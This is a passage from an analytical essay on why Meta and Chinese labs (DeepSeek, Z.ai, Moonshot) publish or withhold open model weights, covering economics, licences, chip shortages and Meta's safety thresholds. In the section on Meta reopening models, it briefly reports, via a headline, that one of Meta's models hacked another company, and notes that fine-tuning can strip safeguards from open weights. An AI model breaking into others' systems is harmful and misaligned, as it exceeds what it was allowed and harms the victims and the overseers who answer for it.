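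Zuckerberg had reasons to shade the truth with both developers and investors. Developers are unlikely to build on a model family that may disappear, so his letter had to sound like a lasting commitment. Investors wanted to hear that giving away expensive models would pay for itself. The Patel interview is more useful because Patel kept asking when the policy would end.

Zuckerberg said that he had not committed to releasing everything. If a model showed some "qualitative change" in its abilities and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible, Meta would keep it. He would not say which abilities he had in mind, and thought the real question was which harmful behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. Patel objected that anyone with the weights can remove safeguards by fine-tuning, and Zuckerberg agreed that some people would try. Patel also said that Meta should write down in advance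 what would stop a release, as other labs had done. Zuckerberg, who had stated no threshold at that stage, called this a fair point about existential risk but said that Meta was concentrating on more ordinary harms, such as fraud and violence.

Patel then asked whether Meta would publish a model that cost $10 billion if it were perfectly safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied. Patel asked whether it really would help, and Zuckerberg described a case in which it might not. If the model became "more of the product itself", publishing it would turn Meta's own product into a cheap commodity. He called that a "trickier economic calculation" and did not think Meta had reached that point.

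This is close to the calculation that Poplar faces when *M* rises. Zuckerberg did not name a figure, but he identified the right variable. More than a year later, he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. Nolan (2025) reported this change in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. Zuckerberg had also told Patel that many investors assumed openness was a temporary phase before Meta made its models proprietary. He thought they did not understand how a company could gain by giving things away. But their suspicion was more compatible with his own stated conditions than he made it sound.

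### Other explanations

Many observers thought Meta was trying to hurt the leading AI companies. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported the view that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a powerful free model. Newton similarly argued in Platformer that giving away OpenAI's core product could hold OpenAI back, though Meta didn't say so. He noted that free models of similar quality were bad for companies charging $20 a month but didn't harm Meta's advertising business.

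It is easy to believe that giving away Llama hurt Meta's competitors, but that doesn't show Meta did it for that reason. Quince loses $4.6 billion from an equally good free model whether or not Poplar means to hurt it. A release that cost Meta money and cost its rivals more would be better evidence, and no Llama release clearly fits that description. Siegler pointed out that Zuckerberg's letter never mentioned OpenAI, though Zuckerberg would be unlikely to announce a plan to hurt competitors. Meta probably welcomed the harm to them, but it had enough reason to publish without it.

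Zuckerberg openly gave recruitment as one reason. Researchers like to work on systems that other people can study and use, and Meta was competing for them with OpenAI and Google. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly his own statements. Recruitment also explains openness in general better than it explains any particular release, since Meta could have attracted many of the same people by publishing papers and smaller models.

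Some readers saw the letter as an attempt to influence regulation. Siegler took its warning against "constraining American innovation" as a possible plea not to regulate AI yet. In 2023 the Biden administration had called for developers to notify the government and test for safety if their models used more than a certain amount of training compute. Newton reported that some advocates of open source feared this would lead to a ban on open models. One of them was Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and longtime member of Meta's board. Startups and universities that relied on Llama also had a reason to oppose such a ban. This shows that Meta wanted to remain free to publish. It is weaker evidence that Meta published to gain political allies, and the terms of Llama 4 are evidence against that motive, since Meta withheld the licence from European developers when faced with rules it found unclear.

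Zuckerberg may also have meant what he said. He told Patel that he lay awake worrying about an untrustworthy government or company having far stronger AI than anyone else, and that he thought wide access was the best protection. His anger at Apple seems genuine. Meta had also been publishing its software for years, including PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for building AI models. But the releases fit both his beliefs and Meta's interests throughout this period, so we can't tell from them which mattered more. A release that he expected to lose money would have been good evidence of conviction, but he told Patel that he would publish as long as it helped Meta.

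### Did anything compel Meta?

Competition made it attractive for Meta to release Llama's weights, but not necessary. If Meta had kept Llama 3.1 private in July 2024, it could still have used the model in its assistant, apps and advertising tools. It would have lost some outside improvements, some recruits, its share of the cloud companies' revenue from that model, and some influence over industry standards. Those losses would have mattered, but Meta had made a profit of $13.5 billion in the previous quarter alone, nearly all of its revenue came from advertising, and no customer was threatening to leave if the weights stayed private.

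Meta's fear of being left outside an industry standard comes closest to having forced the release. If programmers and chip designers had all adapted their work to someone else's model, a private Llama might have become steadily more expensive to run by comparison. But this would have taken years, and Meta could have changed its policy once it saw the problem coming. OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed without this happening to them. They had more revenue from selling access to offset any extra expense, but Meta also had ample revenue.

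Meta chose to publish its Llama models. No government required it to, and it could have responded to the risk of another leak by no longer sending copies to outsiders.

This doesn't settle whether the same abilities would have spread without Meta. Zuckerberg's remark that other open models would exist "anyway" could be correct even though Meta acted freely. But two months later he told Patel that nothing openly available matched the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 or the 405-billion-weight model then in training, and he called the improvement "a big step function". The two statements are compatible if equivalent models were coming soon. They also show how the letter's argument that Meta would lose little advantage by releasing its models can mislead. Meta gave up little relative to OpenAI and Google, which already had comparable models, but people who could use only downloadable weights gained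 a great deal.

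## Why did Meta close its best models and then reopen some?

In 2024 Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would publish its models for as long as doing so helped the company. After Llama 4 came out in April 2025, Meta stopped publishing its best models for more than a year. It then released an older model while keeping a newer one private.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Published |
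| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Private |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Private |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Published, with conditions |

### The retreat from Llama

Llama 4 went badly for Meta. The company advertised a high score for Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots' answers. But the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta published, and LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) calls the release "disastrous" and says it pushed Zuckerberg to rebuild Meta's whole AI organisation. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, which the paper says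 was largely to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. By the end of June 2025 Zuckerberg had set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, described the overhaul as a bet on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Meta never released Behemoth, the huge model that had helped train Maverick. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Wang and other leaders of the new lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model. Meta said in response that its position on open source had not changed and that it expected to train a mix of open and closed models.

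On 30 July Zuckerberg wrote in a letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compared this with his 2024 argument that open models would be safer than the alternatives. The two positions can be reconciled, because he had always reserved the right to withhold a model whose abilities had changed qualitatively, and the letter opens with the claim that Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves. But he didn't connect that claim to any particular model or say what would make a model too dangerous to release.

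He gave investors a more commercial reason on the same day. Some models had grown so large that few outsiders could run them, he said, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. This changed the business case he had made for Llama. If only large companies can run a model, Meta gets less free work from hobbyists and universities, while its rivals benefit as much as before.

In December 2025 CNBC and Bloomberg reported that Meta's new lab was building a model code-named Avocado and might keep its weights private. Bloomberg described a turn towards a model that Meta could sell. CNBC reported another grievance, that DeepSeek had used parts of Llama's architecture in its R1 model. Withholding weights would have done little to prevent this, because Meta had described Llama's architecture (the plan of its layers) in its papers, and a rival could copy it without the weights. DeepSeek did need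 Llama's weights for two smaller models, which it made by training Llama on R1's outputs, but R1 itself has different weights.

DeepSeek had also hurt Meta's pride. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, thought Zuckerberg was roused mainly by seeing the Chinese company overtake Llama.

### Muse Spark

The new lab's first public model, Muse Spark, was closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama. But Zuckerberg promised on the same day that the Muse family would include new open source models.

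Meta's clearest explanation for the gap was organisational and came four months later, in August, when Zuckerberg wrote that the company would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". A new team might well want to see how its first model behaved before releasing copies it could never take back. That would explain a delay, but Meta could have said so at the time.

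Protecting a technical lead is a less convincing explanation, because Meta had little to hide from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta's Muse Spark led on some health and multimodal tests but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out tasks in many steps.

A plan to earn revenue explains the timing better. In July 2026 Meta began charging developers for access to Muse Spark 1.1, at prices meant to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In *Meta Monetizes AI with Muse Spark 1.1 Developer Release*, Pease read this as a change to Meta's open-source strategy. Meta could not have charged much for a model that every cloud company could host. The paid service began three months after the closed release, so this explanation depends on Meta already planning to sell access in April, as Bloomberg's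 December report suggests it was.

### The case for reopening

On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model designed to run on a laptop, and promised to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg defended the decision in a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence can serve everyone.
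2. Anyone who alone controlled such a system would have power over everyone else.
3. If many people have comparable systems, they can check one another.
4. AI companies should therefore distribute the technology widely, and open models help to do that.

He illustrates the third step with lawyers. One person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases without deserving to, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He also argues that a lone attacker with superintelligence could break into almost any computer system, while universal access would let people harden every system. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing.

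The comparison with lawyers leaves out that both sides in a lawsuit get time to prepare and a judge to hear them. A hacker needs to find only one hole, and a hospital that takes six months to update its software is exposed for those six months, however good the available tools are. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. That may be true of Google or the US government, but the hospital would need their help.

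His argument is harder to make for biology, and he is less confident about it. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. He wants governments to control physical materials and approve treatments faster. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could do that for a model on its own servers or for its next release, but not for weights that people had already downloaded.

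The last step of the argument also needs more support. A free app can give billions of people access to a model without giving them its weights, and most of the benefits the essay describes, such as personal tutors and help with starting a business, would come from services like that. Publishing the weights also lets people use a model independently of its provider. If the main danger is a company with too much power, that is a good reason to publish weights, including those of Meta's own best models.

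In the essay, Zuckerberg also appeals to national competition. He wants American open models to be the world's best, and he asks Washington to ease restrictions on training data and protect distillation, though he opposes limits on foreign models. Meta had its own interest in these requests. Bloomberg had reported that Meta was training Avocado partly with other companies' open models, including Alibaba's Qwen. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

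Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*, suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, to reassure investors, and to have a political argument for support from users and government. She also noted that Zuckerberg presented Meta as the American challenger to DeepSeek and Moonshot. These motives are compatible with a sincere fear of concentrated power, and Zuckerberg had described much the same fear in 2024.

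Lower risk is unlikely to be the reason Meta reopened some of its models. According to Fortune's headline for *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), one of Zuckerberg's models had hacked another company days before his essay.

### Two opposite decisions in one week

Meta had promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, but took 66 days. By then its best model was Muse Spark 1.3, which appeared on 2 September. Wang called 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any current Chinese model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish its weights.

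Muse Wonder and a stronger variant, Muse Wonder Full, followed on 12 October. Meta built Muse Wonder for its Muse app, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user. Wang cited security and performance as reasons for keeping it proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). In *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks*, Faridi (2026) connected the launch to Meta's efforts to earn subscription income outside advertising. Zuckerberg expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). Muse Wonder is very close to the exception Zuckerberg had described in 2024, a model that was becoming the product itself.

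Three days after Wonder, Meta published Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) said the company wanted "everyone to have access to the best models", but Meta kept its own best model closed.

Selling the newest model and giving away the previous one can make good business sense. Suppose that Poplar, the imaginary advertising company, now sells $4 billion a year of access to its newest model and $0.5 billion of access to the one before. As in the earlier example, publishing a model halves what Poplar earns from selling access to it, and brings $1.5 billion of other benefits. Publishing the newest model would cost $2 billion in sales, so Poplar keeps it private. Publishing the older one costs $0.25 billion, plus whatever share *s* of the newest model's sales Poplar loses to the free alternative. It gains overall if

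0.25 + 4*s* < 1.5,

which means that *s* must stay below about 31%. Poplar can therefore publish its old model safely only if the new one is clearly better, or comes with something else that customers want. An agent built into apps that people already use might be enough.

### Who can run Muse Spark Open, and on what terms

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, about twice as many as Maverick, and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta demonstrated it on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up about 1,630 gigabytes, so a user has to round the weights to about 10 bits or fewer to fit it on those machines. At 8 bits, the computer reads 42 gigabytes for each token. Apple's chip can read 1.2 terabytes per second, so the two machines can generate at most about 29 tokens per second if they take turns, which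 is fast enough for one person. The equipment is expensive, but a small company could buy it and use the model without any provider seeing what it did.

Glimmer has 30 billion weights, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell it without asking Meta. A Hugging Face user, arpecious, has already posted a model called *Optime 30B* with Glimmer's own description.

Muse Spark Open comes under Meta's own Muse Model License. Meta describes the commercial terms as "limited" and says they let "many developers" use the model for free, so some commercial users must pay or reach an agreement with Meta. The announcement doesn't give the cut-off or the price. "Many developers" sounds narrower than Llama's licence, which required only the very largest companies to ask permission, but Meta may have been cautious in its wording.

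Users must also request access to download the model from Hugging Face, according to Mixpeek, a company that sells search tools to AI developers. Hugging Face lets publishers approve each request by hand or automatically accept everyone who agrees to the terms. With automatic approval, the request would be little more than a form to fill in. Even manual approval would stop only people who could not get a copy from somebody else, as Meta learned with the first LLaMA. The conditions may help Meta charge large businesses, but they will do little to keep the model from a determined criminal.

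### The safety thresholds

Dwarkesh Patel told Zuckerberg in 2024 that Meta should write down in advance what would stop a release. Meta has since done so. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta published the day it launched Muse Spark, describes the second version of its rules. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains the rules themselves, which cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. For each, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. In one scenario, AI cheaply finds and exploits flaws in popular software that expert teams would need a month or more to find. In another, small groups with little skill succeed at complex chemical or biological work.

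| Risk level | What the model could do | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release it |
| High | Could substantially contribute if released | Release it only after safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Could contribute even during development, or could uniquely enable a scenario in a way that safeguards cannot prevent | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable; release it only if the risk falls to moderate |

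Meta's staff usually test a version of a model without safeguards, assign it a risk level, and then judge how much the safeguards reduce that risk. Their judgment depends heavily on whether the weights will be public, since filters and account bans protect only a closed model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, but further training can undo it, and the release came with tools for doing that training. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) advertised support for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If Meta applies its rules strictly, it should very rarely publish the weights of a model that rates as high-risk before safeguards.

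The rules are also strict because, in several of the cyber scenarios, Meta compares what its model makes possible with what people could do without frontier AI. An equally dangerous model from DeepSeek would therefore not lower the rating of Meta's model. In these scenarios, Meta shouldn't be able to appeal to marginal risk, or to Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that other open models would exist anyway, although the word "uniquely" in the definition of the critical level may leave some room for both.

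Much depends on who applies the rules. Under the April version, either Wang, the Chief AI Officer, or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who supports him, makes the decision. Wang also leads the work of building and promoting the models. In his August essay, Zuckerberg gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. That is an improvement, but he did not mention a veto over individual releases, and he acknowledged that he still controls Meta.

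Meta announced in October that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds of its "Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which, judging by its name, is probably a later version of the April rules. It published detailed results with the model and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Releasing a closed model before the full report would be tolerable, because Meta could withdraw the model if outside readers found a serious mistake, but it can't withdraw open weights that people have already downloaded.

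### What else Meta could have done

Competitors influenced all of these decisions without necessarily forcing them. Meta lost its open-weight lead to DeepSeek and rebuilt its lab. It saw OpenAI and Anthropic selling access to their models and began to do the same. Then Chinese open models came close to the American frontier, and Meta started publishing models again.

Competition would have explained the opposite decisions just as well. DeepSeek's success gave Meta a reason to stop helping rivals, but also a reason to publish a better model. To say that competition forced Meta's decisions, we would need to show that the alternatives would have done the company too much harm, and each time at least one would not have.

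| Decision | Alternative | Likely cost to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold Muse Spark | Publish it, as with Llama 4 | Weaker sales when paid access began in July |
| Publish Glimmer and promise Muse Spark 1.2 | Publish Glimmer alone | A weaker claim to lead American open models |
| Publish Muse Spark Open | Delay it again or cancel it | Embarrassment, and fewer outside developers |
| Withhold Muse Wonder | Publish it too | Some of the agent's subscription income |

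None of these would have endangered a company with Meta's advertising income. The October decisions are the strongest evidence that Meta had a choice, because it withheld one model and published another within three days, while facing the same competitors in nearly the same market. A defender of the competition theory could reply that Meta was following a single strategy of selling its newest model and using the older one to attract developers. That is probably what Meta was thinking, but it still means the releases depended on what Meta preferred to earn and from whom. Meta's indecision about 1.3 also makes little sense if the market had already forced its decision.

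Meta changed course twice in about eighteen months, first by withholding the successor to Llama and then by publishing Muse Spark 1.2. The second change was only partial, as Chen (2026) noted in the headline *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. By mid-October the company was publishing its strong models late or not at all.

The changes in policy may have had less effect than they suggest on what people could download. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States, and it probably would not have added "from the United States" if the model had beaten the best Chinese ones. Wang claimed that 1.3 was ahead of every current Chinese model. If he was right, its weights would have added the most to what was publicly available in September, but Meta had not decided to publish them.

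## Why do DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish their weights?

Meta could give models away because nearly all its revenue came from advertising. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI have no advertising business to support them. They sell access to their models, like Quince in the earlier example, which lost $4.6 billion a year by publishing its weights. Yet all three have published models that ranked among the best available to download.

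### DeepSeek and R1

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, could ignore this problem at first because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything. He explained his policy to a Chinese business outlet in July 2024, half a year before R1 made the company famous. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an English version in *Deepseek*.

The interviewer asked what would protect DeepSeek if it gave away its inventions. Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He thought a company's lasting protection was a team that knew how to innovate. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers felt proud when other people followed their work. He saw openness as more cultural than commercial, though he expected it to earn the company respect and attract staff. He also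 hoped other firms would build products on DeepSeek's models so his own team could focus on research.

Later in the interview, Liang qualified the point about moats. Technology has no secrets, he said, but copying it takes time and money, which is why Nvidia's lead in chips remains wide. If so, a lab that keeps its weights private can charge more than its rivals for a while. Liang could do without that extra income, since by his account DeepSeek's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

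DeepSeek clearly had a free choice when it published R1's weights in January 2025. It could have kept the weights and sold R1 through its API, as OpenAI did with its comparable model, o1. It had no outside investors to please. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which let anyone, including its competitors, host the model and charge for it.

DeepSeek still earned money from R1 after publishing its weights. Many Chinese businesses and government bodies connected R1 to their internal systems, and those that ran their own copies owed DeepSeek nothing. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concludes that DeepSeek's business revenue must come from paying API customers. In early 2025 DeepSeek put R1's API income at $562,027 a day, 545% more than the cost of running the model, which implies a daily cost of about $87,000. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, calls that margin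 theoretical, so the real one may have been lower. But the figures suggest that a lab can publish a model and still sell access to it at a profit.

### What Liang reportedly told investors

By spring 2026 DeepSeek needed more money than Liang could provide. Until then it had relied entirely on his wealth, according to The Information (2026). GZERO Media noted that he had been reluctant to take outside investment that might end the company's openness. On 20 May he spoke for nearly four hours to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, and a transcript leaked in July.

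DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that Liang had suspended a second funding round, partly out of frustration at the coverage of his comments, but Bloomberg had not verified the transcript at that point. His reaction suggests the transcript is at least partly genuine. So does TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026), which reported two months before the leak that Liang had told investors open-source research would come before commercialization. The exact wording is less reliable because it was machine-transcribed and translated.

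According to a blogger's annotated copy, *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026), Liang sees no inevitable benefit in closed models and asks what ByteDance has gained by keeping its models closed. He hopes other companies will host DeepSeek's models and isn't worried about the competition, because running them cheaply is very hard even for someone who knows how they work. He says DeepSeek publishes the same model it runs itself. He is even willing to help Alibaba, Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) and Moonshot, since DeepSeek has already made its work public.

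Liang had an obvious reason to tell investors that openness would not hurt revenue, so his remarks about staff are more revealing. He called the stability of his team the company's only core interest. According to *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, a blogger's study of the transcript, he said that open models and low prices give employees a sense of accomplishment and hold the organization together. When DeepSeek cut the price of one model by three quarters, many employees cheered in the company chat.

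Liang had good reason to worry about keeping people. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) recounts that by April 2026 DeepSeek had lost core researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi, among others. Openness evidently wasn't enough to keep everyone, and Liang told investors that share options from the new funding had substantially reduced the risk of losing people.

The blogger suspects that DeepSeek made "a virtue of necessity". A lab with a hedge fund behind it, few chips and a home market where it is hard to get consumers to pay gives up little by forgoing profit. This inference about Liang's motives fits R1 well but fits DeepSeek's next major release less well.

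### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek published V4 on 24 April 2026, again under the MIT licence, while other Chinese labs were moving away from open releases. It had just begun looking for outside money to train larger models and keep its staff. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, and Willison thought it was the largest open-weight model yet (*DeepSeek V4*, 2026).

A company short of money might well have kept V4 to itself for six months. DeepSeek published it at once, which is better evidence of Liang's sincerity than publishing R1 was, though it doesn't show whether he values openness for its own sake or believes that DeepSeek loses nothing by it.

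Outside investors may eventually want a different policy, but they will find it hard to impose one on Liang, who put up 40% of the first funding round himself (The Low Down, 2026). His own promises seem to have weakened slightly. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek would not switch to closed source, but in the 2026 transcript he says only that its strongest model "may" be open. Fan and Li report a pledge to keep developing open models, which would not rule out some closed ones. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, reports that an updated V4-Pro was available through the API in August before its weights were. The weights were released later.

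### Z.ai's change of policy

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, when it sold mainly to Chinese companies. Li Zixuan, its director of product, said in an October 2025 interview (The Cognitive Revolution, *China's AI Upstarts*) that this changed because Z.ai learned from DeepSeek's R1 that a lab could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. Li compared this to making a cake bigger before taking a bite of it.

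Z.ai wanted fame in America partly because it would help sales in China. Li said that Chinese technology media closely follow what prominent Americans post about AI, and that Chinese companies pay attention to a model's reputation abroad.

American customers were also hard to reach without publishing weights. Li said that they "just don't accept your API", because they want their data stored in the United States. With open weights, they can run the model on their own chips or use an American hosting company. One of the interviewers, Nathan Lambert, said that he could not sign up for such an API at work but did use the outputs of Chinese models to train his own. Z.ai earns nothing directly from a user like that, but he knows its work and talks about it in public.

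Li named contributing to research as the top priority. The podcast's host instead called the Chinese labs' openness a practical marketing tactic. The timing favours the host's explanation, since Z.ai presumably cared about research in 2024 too, when its flagship was closed. R1 changed Z.ai's view of what openness could do for business. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) treats Li's account as evidence that Chinese firms have their own reasons to publish, whatever the government wants.

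Z.ai now has to compete with other companies that host its models. Customers often ask what it offers that they couldn't get by running the weights themselves. Li said it offers faster responses, added tools such as search, and a subscription for programmers, which makes customers less likely to leave. Half of Z.ai's overseas revenue came from the United States, although India had more users.

In late November 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 without its weights, which it promised to publish after "necessary safety hardening". Willison had to buy a subscription to try the model because it wasn't yet available through the regular API. Z.ai may well need the time for safety work. The delay also makes it the model's only seller for a while, and it came after Chinese officials had begun talking to Z.ai and other firms about limits on the most advanced models.

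### Moonshot and the Kimi licences

Moonshot sells API access to its models and subscriptions to its Kimi apps, which cost between $19 and $199 a month outside China, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI* (2026). It charges far more than its Chinese rivals. In July, a million tokens of output cost $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, compared with $50 from Anthropic's Fable (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot could therefore lose a lot of money if other companies hosted its models for less, and its licences have become stricter.

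| Model | Weights published | What a company must do to sell access to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Keep the licence notice |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Display the name "Kimi K2" if it has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Keep the licence notice |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Reach an agreement with Moonshot if its revenue is above $20 million |

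Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July on Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page. For those eleven days it had no competition from other hosts. The weights filled 1.56 terabytes. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) found seven providers offering the model, most at Moonshot's own price. The licence may have kept them from undercutting Moonshot, or they may have been unable to run such a large model for less.

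Sacra estimates that Moonshot's annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to $1 billion in August. The company had also grown under K2's looser licence. According to KrASIA (2026), its founder, Yang Zhilin, wrote to staff late in 2025 that overseas API revenue had quadrupled since November. Moonshot therefore grew quickly while publishing its weights, but we can't tell how much faster it might have grown with closed models.

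Cathay Capital's *Behind the Term Sheet* says Moonshot publishes its weights to earn developers' trust, attract talent and get independent confirmation that its models are good. Cathay, as an investor, has an interest in making the company look attractive, but the last benefit at least is easy to see. Fortune reports that Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its own coding agent, which probably did more for Moonshot's reputation than a high benchmark score it published itself.

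### The shortage of chips

Many analysts connect these releases to American export controls, which have limited the chips Chinese labs can buy since 2022. According to Cheung and Wang, Liang told investors that China has only 5% as much compute as the United States.

A lab needs chips to train a model and then more chips to answer each customer's requests. If it has too few, it must turn customers away, and it loses nothing when another company serves them. Suppose that Rowan, an imaginary lab, can serve *C* tokens a day, customers want *D* tokens a day at its current price, and a share *s* of that demand moves to other hosts when it publishes. Rowan sells as much as before provided that

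(1 − s)D ≥ C, or equivalently s ≤ 1 − C/D.

In the table, customers want 100 billion tokens a day.

| Rowan's capacity (billion tokens a day) | Demand that moves to other hosts | Rowan's sales before and after publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 40 and 40 |
| 40 | 70% | 40 and 30 |
| 90 | 50% | 90 and 50 |

In the first row, Rowan could not have served the customers who leave, so it loses no sales by publishing. Publishing may also bring it more users and wider recognition, attract researchers who want to work there, and let outsiders find cheaper ways to run the model that Rowan can copy. Some of the new users will be companies that would never have sent their data to Rowan.

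Moonshot and DeepSeek have both been short of computing capacity. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that after Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, its API capacity became so tight that some business customers offered tens of millions of dollars in commitments and prepayments for priority. When DeepSeek announced V4, it warned that a lack of advanced chips limited how many V4-Pro requests it could serve. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told Scientific American that open weights let a company in this position extend its influence beyond the users it can serve itself. Chan thinks that limited compute makes publishing more attractive, though Scientific American notes that the export controls do not fully explain the Chinese labs' choice.

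One reason to doubt the argument is that another company may be able to run the model more cheaply than the lab that made it, especially if the lab is short of chips. ChinaTalk notes that American companies increasingly use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which can do about twice as much work by using numbers with fewer bits, while DeepSeek has had to use an older generation. An American host could therefore take customers DeepSeek could have served, as in the table's second row.

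Fireworks AI, a Californian company that deploys Chinese open models for large businesses, has passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, an investor says in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026). The Information put DeepSeek's annualized revenue at $400 million or more in July. DeepSeek gets no share of what Fireworks earns from DeepSeek's models. How much it loses depends on how many of those businesses would otherwise have bought from DeepSeek, and many probably wouldn't have trusted a Chinese API.

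Rowan could also respond to a shortage by raising its price until customers wanted only the 40 billion tokens it can serve. In the leaked transcript, Liang says that doubling DeepSeek's prices would barely reduce usage. If he is right, a closed lab could nearly double its revenue by doing the same. A lab that has published its weights has less freedom to raise prices, because customers can switch to another host. Scarce chips therefore give a lab a reason to keep its weights private as well as a reason to publish them.

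A lab could use other people's chips without publishing its weights, by sending them only to chosen cloud companies and taking a share of the revenue. Moonshot's licence for K3 combines the two approaches, since anyone can download the weights but large hosts must reach an agreement with Moonshot. The company can enforce this requirement more easily than most restrictions on open models, because large hosts advertise what they sell and can be sued.

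The shortage may not last. In the table's last row, where it has eased, Rowan can serve 90 billion tokens a day, and losing half the demand cuts its sales by 40 billion tokens. If scarce chips were the main reason for publishing, we would expect Chinese labs to publish less as they acquire more chips. ByteDance, which is richer than these startups, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba, which has a cloud business to promote, withholds some of its best models. Both cases fit the prediction, but neither shows that chips were the reason.

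### From Llama to R1 to the rest

These labs relied less on Meta's weights than people sometimes assume. DeepSeek used Llama's weights only for two smaller models distilled from R1. Z.ai published its first GLM paper in 2021, two years before Meta released the first LLaMA. Moonshot built K3 on its own new design.

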